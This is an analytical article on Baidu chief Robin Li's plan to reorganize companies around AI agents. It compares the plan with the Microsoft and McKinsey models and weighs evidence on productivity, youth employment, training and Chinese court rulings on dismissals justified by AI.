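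Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker, as the J-curve predicts. But this comparison leaves out firms that failed before 2021, so it overstates what a company could expect when it starts using AI.

The losses were worst in plants at least 25 years old, and these plants are the most relevant to Li's claim. As they adopted AI, they dropped management practices that had worked well. Ordinary workers took less part in reviewing performance figures and knew less about production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this alone would have cut productivity by about 30%, and say it explains roughly half of the 68% loss they estimate for old plants. Percentage losses compound, so half is probably too high. Their figures imply that these plants would still have lost about 52% if they had kept those practices.

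This is good evidence that organization affects what a company gets from AI, but not that the old organization was the obstacle. The old plants lost part of a system that collected workers' knowledge and kept everyone informed about production. Li calls for both in his second and third principles. A company that rebuilds itself around agents could easily destroy a low-tech system that already does this, such as a whiteboard where workers list each day's problems.

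Firms whose strategy was to grow through new products and markets lost less at first than other firms, but competing on low costs did not reduce early losses. Li's third opportunity, creating and finding new markets, may deserve more attention than his speech gave it.

### Baidu, Microsoft and McKinsey

Like Li, Microsoft has called for companies to reorganize. In 2025 it introduced the "Frontier Firm", which develops in three stages. First every employee gets an AI assistant, then agents join teams and take on particular tasks, and finally people set the direction while agents run whole processes. Microsoft also proposes replacing the organization chart with a "work chart", in which teams form around goals instead of departments. According to DoNews, Microsoft's 2026 *Work Trend Index*, a yearly report on working life, found that employees and teams had adopted AI, but processes, cooperation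 between departments and ways of judging performance had not changed.

The consulting firm McKinsey calls its version the "agentic organization". McKinsey imagines a flat network of small teams, in which two to five people might supervise 50 to 100 agents that run a process from start to finish.

| Proposal | What would change | What its author sells |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent organization (Baidu) | Tasks replace posts, a shared platform stores know-how, and measured loops improve the work | Agents, models, cloud computing and AI chips |
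| Frontier Firm (Microsoft) | Teams form around goals, and agents gradually take over whole processes | AI assistants, agents, cloud computing and engineers to install them |
| Agentic organization (McKinsey) | Small teams supervise many agents | Advice on reorganizing |

Li, Microsoft and McKinsey would all replace departments with small groups that pursue a result. Li says the most about how to preserve employees' knowledge. Microsoft's plan is the easiest to follow because a company can stop after the first stage if the next isn't worthwhile. McKinsey's ratio of agents to people is the most specific idea and the riskiest, because five people can't check much of what 100 agents do.

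DoNews says that Microsoft stresses the form of the organization and McKinsey the method, while Li explains how an organization grows by itself. 钛媒体 draws the same contrast in almost the same words, so the contrast may well come from Baidu. It doesn't describe Li's position very well, because he told Yang that someone at the top has to decide where AI should do the work.

Agreement among these three companies adds little to the evidence, because each would earn more if clients believed they had to reorganize. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing research that doesn't flatter its products. Its staff co-wrote the study that found no change in meetings and the one in which a fixed procedure made documents worse.

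钛媒体 cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that the highest level on OpenAI's internal scale of AI progress is AI that can do the work of an entire organization. If AI reaches that level soon, a structure designed for people and agents to share tasks may not last long enough to repay the cost of building it.

### Companies that reorganized

The clearest success among the published cases is a European energy company, which DoNews describes based on an article by the consulting firm BCG. The company ran many AI pilots that worked individually but barely affected its overall results, and things improved only after it redesigned how it dealt with customers. DoNews gives no figures, and BCG sells this kind of redesign. The company changed particular processes, a much smaller change than replacing every post with a network of tasks.

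Haier, a Chinese maker of home appliances, went much further, before generative AI existed. In 2005, its chief executive, Zhang Ruimin, began breaking the company into what eventually became about 4,000 small businesses, most with 10 to 15 people. Each found its own customers, hired its own staff and bought services from the others under contract. Haier removed more than 10,000 middle managers in the process.

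Haier kept growing and became one of the largest appliance makers in the world, so a large firm can do without most of its middle ranks. That is an exception to ifanr's observation that companies return to hierarchy once they have more than a few hundred people. But part of the growth came from buying other businesses, including General Electric's appliance division in 2016. Haier also complicates Li's argument about timing, because it broke up its hierarchy without AI agents. If that change helped, the case resembles the second version of the retailer's figures, in which the new refund rule produced almost all the gain. Contracts and profit targets held Haier's units together, and Li's plan has no obvious equivalent.

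Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, is a recent test of the opposite approach, in which AI comes first. In February 2026, shortly before Dorsey's essay on hierarchy, Block announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey said that AI tools and smaller, flatter teams had changed what it takes to run a company. Block had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so it might have cut some of these jobs anyway.

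Block will look successful on the usual measures whatever AI contributes. If gross profit stays the same while staff falls from 10,000 to 6,000, gross profit per employee rises by 67%. A more informative test is whether Block still launches products, prevents fraud and keeps its customers a few years from now, when it can no longer rely on work the departed employees did before they left.

McElheran and colleagues cite the Swedish payments company Klarna as an example of a company undoing an AI project. Klarna replaced large numbers of employees with chatbots, then had to hire people again because the quality was too low. They also mention Tesla, where excessive automation delayed production of the Model 3 car. The Alibaba experiment suggests that a company could make Klarna's mistake because quick replies and good ratings are visible immediately, while unsolved problems show up later, when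 customers return or leave.

Li could reply that Klarna only replaced people with chatbots and didn't redesign the work around AI. That may be true, but he could excuse almost any failure that way. Klarna also succeeded with AlphaEvolve on a problem whose solutions could be scored exactly, and it didn't need to redesign the company to do so.

### China's "AI Plus" policy

Chinese companies have some official encouragement to follow Li's advice. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. It encouraged companies to build AI into their strategy, organizational structure and business processes if they are able to. It also called for new forms of organization and management in which people and machines work together, and for "AI-native" companies whose basic operations depend on AI.

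The guidelines don't require companies to reorganize, abolish fixed posts or store employees' know-how. Their main numerical targets are for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A company can help meet those targets by giving agents to its existing departments. Officials who want to show progress therefore have more reason to count new tools than to ask whether the work has changed.

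## What would the plan mean for employees?

Li predicted that jobs would converge on roughly two kinds, builders and sellers, rather than disappear. 凤凰网科技 describes them as "creators" and "connectors", so "seller" covers much more than sales.

Baidu also showed the audience a video in which a digital human asked Li whether it could be a chief executive, and Li said no. When it asked what was at the core of an organization, Li answered that it was still people, according to 零态LT. 钛媒体 reports that Li thinks AI can't bear pressure and responsibility in place of a chief executive. These remarks don't address how many employees a company will need.

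### Builders, sellers and everyone else

The two categories, builder and seller, suit an internet company. A programmer is a builder, an account manager is a seller, and a forward-deployed engineer is both. The categories work less well for people whose job is to keep something safe, correct or running.

| Occupation | Building | Selling | Work that fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Improving how a ward hands over patients | Reassuring patients and families | Giving medicines, noticing that a patient is getting worse |
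| Auditor | Designing new checks | Persuading managers to act on findings | Reporting what a department would rather hide |
| Machine operator | Suggesting a better cutting plan | Very little | Loading metal, clearing jams, stopping a dangerous machine |
| Middle manager | Redesigning a process | Keeping a team's trust | Choosing between competing demands and answering for the result |

The auditor probably fits worst. A seller succeeds when the buyer feels a connection, but an auditor who gets on too well with a department may miss its fraud. Auditors do need trust, but mainly from the people who rely on their reports.

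The machine operator's job could split in two. At Haigao Laser, the technicians who used to plan the cuts might become builders by helping to improve Famou's algorithm. Someone still has to look after the machines, and that work involves neither creating anything new nor winning anyone's trust.

Li said "roughly" two kinds of employee, and may have been thinking mainly of office work. He could also define "builder" to include anyone who produces a result, but then the forecast would tell employees very little. A third category, for people who check, maintain and take responsibility, would solve most of the problem, and Li's own remark about chief executives suggests one. The omission could matter because a company that bases pay and promotion on building and selling will undervalue people who succeed when nothing goes wrong.

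### Fewer people per task, or more tasks

财经网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”：智能组织是AI时代的新厂房* (2026), a press text, gives Li's explanation of asset-light operation. He says a company whose employees lead groups of agents can expand without adding staff and can run many small experiments at once instead of betting on one team. Each task then needs fewer people, but the ability to run more experiments makes more tasks worth doing.

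Baidu's digital-human unit reported a 125.3% rise in output per person. If a department of 100 people achieved the same rise, the number of staff it needed would depend on how much more work it found to do.

| Work compared with before | Employees needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 44 |
| 50% more | 67 |
| Twice as much | 89 |
| Three times as much | 133 |

The department needs about 2.25 times as much work to keep everyone busy. That may be realistic for software, since the furniture retailer probably has a long list of website improvements that were never worth a programmer's time. But customers won't send more complaints about late sofas just because the company can answer them more cheaply, so the complaints team is more likely to shrink.

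A company can shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a retailer has 100 complaints clerks, 20 of them leave each year, and it now needs only 80. It can get there by not hiring for a year. The 20 people it would have hired lose out, but they are often young and aren't included in counts of layoffs.

### What US payrolls show

Something like this may be happening in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups.

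| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three less exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

The first two rows are evidence that AI has had little effect on employment. Employment grew even in the most exposed occupations, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. They cite three 2025 studies, by Chandar, Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and Gimbel and colleagues, that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

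The last two rows give the study's best-known figure, that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers. It fell by 11% instead of rising by 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young people comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving.

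Much of the 19% gap may reflect which jobs young people get rather than how many have one. If two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people and ten move from the exposed group to the other, employment becomes 90 in one and 110 in the other, an 18% gap, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, though that is still a poor result when employment at the same firms grew by 6%.

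Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) warn in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they can't say how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI spread, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

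The declines in employment for young workers are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. Li's call for agents that do a department's work, instead of only helping individuals, sounds closer to automation, so companies that follow it may hire fewer young people. But the payroll data don't record how firms organize work, so researchers can't use them to test this directly.

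The second detail is that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, but rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Li's second principle would turn tacit knowledge into codified knowledge. According to 财经网, he wants to package top employees' experience in agents that a company can deploy worldwide in milliseconds and run around the clock. If that succeeds, experienced employees may lose some of the protection their know-how now gives them, so they have another reason not to share it.

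### Accounts from China

The Chinese evidence here comes from individual workers and can't be compared with millions of US payroll records. For *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？*, a Workers' Daily report, 周 (2026) interviewed a technician who makes false teeth. The technician said that work that used to need five technicians now needs two, especially at small clinics. Bonuses had fallen, and some colleagues were preparing to leave. The cause was digital equipment in general, not AI agents.

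Yu Yue, a lawyer in Beijing, told the newspaper that legal teams need fewer assistants because AI does much of the basic work. Since about early 2025, Yu has seen disputes in which companies cited AI as a reason to cut staff.

The technician's account suggests that employees' bonuses may shrink when there is less work to do, a loss that the US study could miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting employment rather than pay, but they measured base pay, which excludes bonuses.

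### How do beginners become experts?

Simple tasks help cover beginners' salaries and teach them the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring juniors, while making experienced staff more productive. Yu said legal assistants now have to judge AI's output and do more advanced work. But assistants used to develop that judgment partly by doing the routine work themselves.

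A company may not notice the damage for years. Suppose the retailer has ten expert complaints clerks, and two leave each year. A beginner needs four years to become an expert, and half leave before then, so the retailer hires four beginners a year to replace the two experts. Then AI agents take over the simple complaints, and the retailer hires only one beginner a year.

| End of year | Expert clerks |
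|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 4 |

For four years the retailer saves money and seems to lose nothing, because the people it hired earlier are still becoming experts. Then it begins to run out of experts whose know-how it can store. It could hire them from competitors, unless those companies have all saved money in the same way. The skills it has already stored would help only until someone had to revise them.

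The new graduate at Baidu who delivered a complete request in a day with AI's help is a good counterexample. If beginners can be that useful almost immediately, companies have a stronger reason to hire them. The graduate also saw every stage of the work, from the first analysis to the final test, instead of learning only one part.

Baidu's Luo Yu wants people to build their abilities on what the company has accumulated, 紫牛新闻 reports. The customer-support study described earlier offers some evidence that this can work, because workers kept part of their improvement when the AI tool went down. But while using the tool, they still talked to customers and decided which suggestions to use. A beginner who only approves an AI agent's finished work may learn much less.

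Baidu can't tell from a single delivery how much the graduate learned. It could find out by giving new graduates an agent's work with known faults, once when they join and again a year later. If they get better at finding the faults, they are gaining the judgment the company will need. Delivering requests faster wouldn't be enough to show this, because the speed may come from improvements in the agent.

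Companies can also set aside some work for training. The retailer could ask a new clerk to answer four complaints a day before seeing the agent's reply, then discuss the differences with an expert. If each complaint takes an extra 15 minutes, the training would take an hour of the clerk's day, plus some of the expert's time. The discussions would also uncover know-how that is missing from the company's skills. But a trained clerk can take a job elsewhere, so each company has some reason to leave the training to other companies.

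### Can a Chinese company change or end a job because of AI?

A company in China can't turn testers into builders just by announcing a new structure. Under the *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China*, a lawful contract binds both sides, and Article 35 requires them to agree in writing before changing its terms. Article 4 also requires a company to consult employees and the union on rules about pay, training and workloads. Courts still allow reasonable reassignments. In comments published with a November 2026 case in 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), the judge says that a company may move people when the business needs it, but must explain the change and may not cut pay or add work so sharply that it drives people out.

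If employees refuse a change, employers often turn to Article 40(3). It allows dismissal with 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, if three conditions hold:

1. The objective circumstances on which the parties based the contract have changed greatly.
2. The change has made it impossible to carry out the contract.
3. The company has negotiated with the employee over changing the contract, and they couldn't agree.

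In four cases published between December 2025 and November 2026, companies relied on AI or automation to justify a dismissal and lost.

The first case concerned a Beijing employee who had collected map data by hand since 2009. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm's note, says the employer decided in early 2024 to switch to automated collection using AI, closed the employee's department, and later dismissed the employee. NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that an arbitration panel ruled that adopting AI was a business choice, not an event outside the company's control. By ending the contract, the company had shifted the cost of new technology to the employee.

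A 35-year-old supervisor at a financial technology company in Hangzhou checked the quality of an AI model's work. In early 2025 the company said AI could now do this checking, which people often expect to remain a human job. It offered him an ordinary post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The courts awarded him more than 260,000 yuan, 周 reports.

The Guangzhou case is the closest to Li's plan. *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (赵, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, describes a company that abolished its graphic designer post and created a broader one for designers who handle a whole campaign. The company discussed severance with its graphic designer but couldn't prove it had offered the new post. Two courts ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan more. Judge Chen Shiyuan said the new post showed the company still needed design skills. A company that merges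 narrow jobs into "builder" jobs would face the same difficulty, because the broader job is evidence that the work still exists.

In the most recent case, an employer said automated finance software had made a cashier's post unnecessary. Before any talks began, it decided the cashier was unsuitable for its vacancies, and it then said it would "not proceed" with a transfer. Its own trade union objected. The court ordered the employer to pay another 78,000 yuan in compensation. 水母网 says Yantai's intermediate court published the case, while Beijing Daily's *以岗位被AI取代为由裁员，是否合法？* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same case to the Nanshan district court in Shenzhen.

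These decisions don't ban all AI-related dismissals. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) calls the Hangzhou decision a significant precedent, but Chinese courts aren't bound by one another's rulings as common-law courts often are. Chen said judges have to look at each industry and post. AI replacement might count as a major change if it was unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The court would also consider whether the work had permanently disappeared and whether training or a transfer could have kept the employee on.

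*Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) is too broad a headline. An employer and employee can still agree to end the contract. Article 41 also allows larger layoffs after "major technological innovation", if the company still has too many people after changing their contracts. It applies to cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce, and the company has to consult staff and report its plan to the authorities. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, thinks AI replacement belongs under this article rather than Article 40(3). On that reading, a large company could use AI as a legal ground for dismissing 20 people but not for dismissing one. Yu said few companies have managed such layoffs, because the standards are unclear and the procedure is strict and expensive.

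The penalty for an unlawful dismissal is also limited. Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year worked, and Article 87 doubles it. If the retailer unlawfully dismisses a clerk who earns 10,000 yuan a month and has worked there for eight years, it owes 160,000 yuan instead of 80,000. An agent that fully replaced the clerk would save the extra 80,000 yuan in wages in eight months, before the cost of tokens. The clerk can ask for the job back instead, which makes the law a stronger protection if the work still exists.

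The law gives companies a reason to retrain people, which is compatible with Li's plan. But it protects people who already have contracts. A company that wants fewer employees can avoid most of these disputes by not replacing those who leave, so the rules may shift some of the harm from AI to young applicants. In early 2026, trade union delegates at Shanghai's annual political meetings discussed whether existing rules fit AI and how the law should help workers develop their abilities, according to 工人日报 (2026).

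### What would managers do?

The economist He Fan told Baidu's forum that the aim is to reorganize work so that AI makes people more valuable, not to replace them. He expects managers to take responsibility for processes instead of assigning tasks.

Ren Xin, founder of a venture called AI炼金术 ("AI Alchemy"), argued more sharply at the same forum that AI is a competitor to the organization itself (千龙网, *AI时代企业组织形态如何变革？*, 2026). Middle managers have mainly gathered information, kept people informed and chased progress, and agents can now do all of this. A company that adds agents but keeps its hierarchy therefore pays for two systems of coordination.

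Ren said middle managers should move to setting goals, judging risks, taking responsibility and handling exceptions, rather than simply being cut. But there may not be enough of that work for everyone. If each manager supervises five people, a company with 1,000 front-line employees needs about 250 managers at all levels. If agents let each manager supervise ten, it needs 111. The other roughly 140 would have to find work as builders, sellers or something else.

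Ren may also underestimate what managers do. An agent can make sure everyone at the retailer knows its carriers can't keep the five-day delivery promise, but somebody still has to decide whether to drop the promise and persuade the sales department to accept the decision.

He Junjie, Baidu's head of human resources, spoke more about people in general than about managers, saying that their role is crucial in the AI era and that companies have to change their idea of talent. He called reorganizing a compulsory exam question with no standard answer. He also wants companies to make their organizational abilities visible and measurable.

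An agent that assigns tasks and tracks progress needs a continuous record of who did what, and a company can use the same record to judge people. Labor specialists see a risk in this. Yu told Workers' Daily that algorithms can make performance reviews less fair if their data or design is biased, and that constant monitoring can violate employees' privacy. Cheng Huibing, a judge in Beijing, doubted that employees can freely consent to such systems when the employer has more power and information. Shen thinks China's data protection rules don't adequately account for the employment relationship, and wants employees to have a collective say in what data employers collect and how they use it.

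He Fan describes managers as people who take responsibility, which could address part of this concern. An employee who thinks an agent has assigned or scored work unfairly could appeal to a manager with the authority to overrule it. But a manager with ten people has half as much time for each as a manager with five, so appeals will help little unless agents save managers enough time to investigate them.
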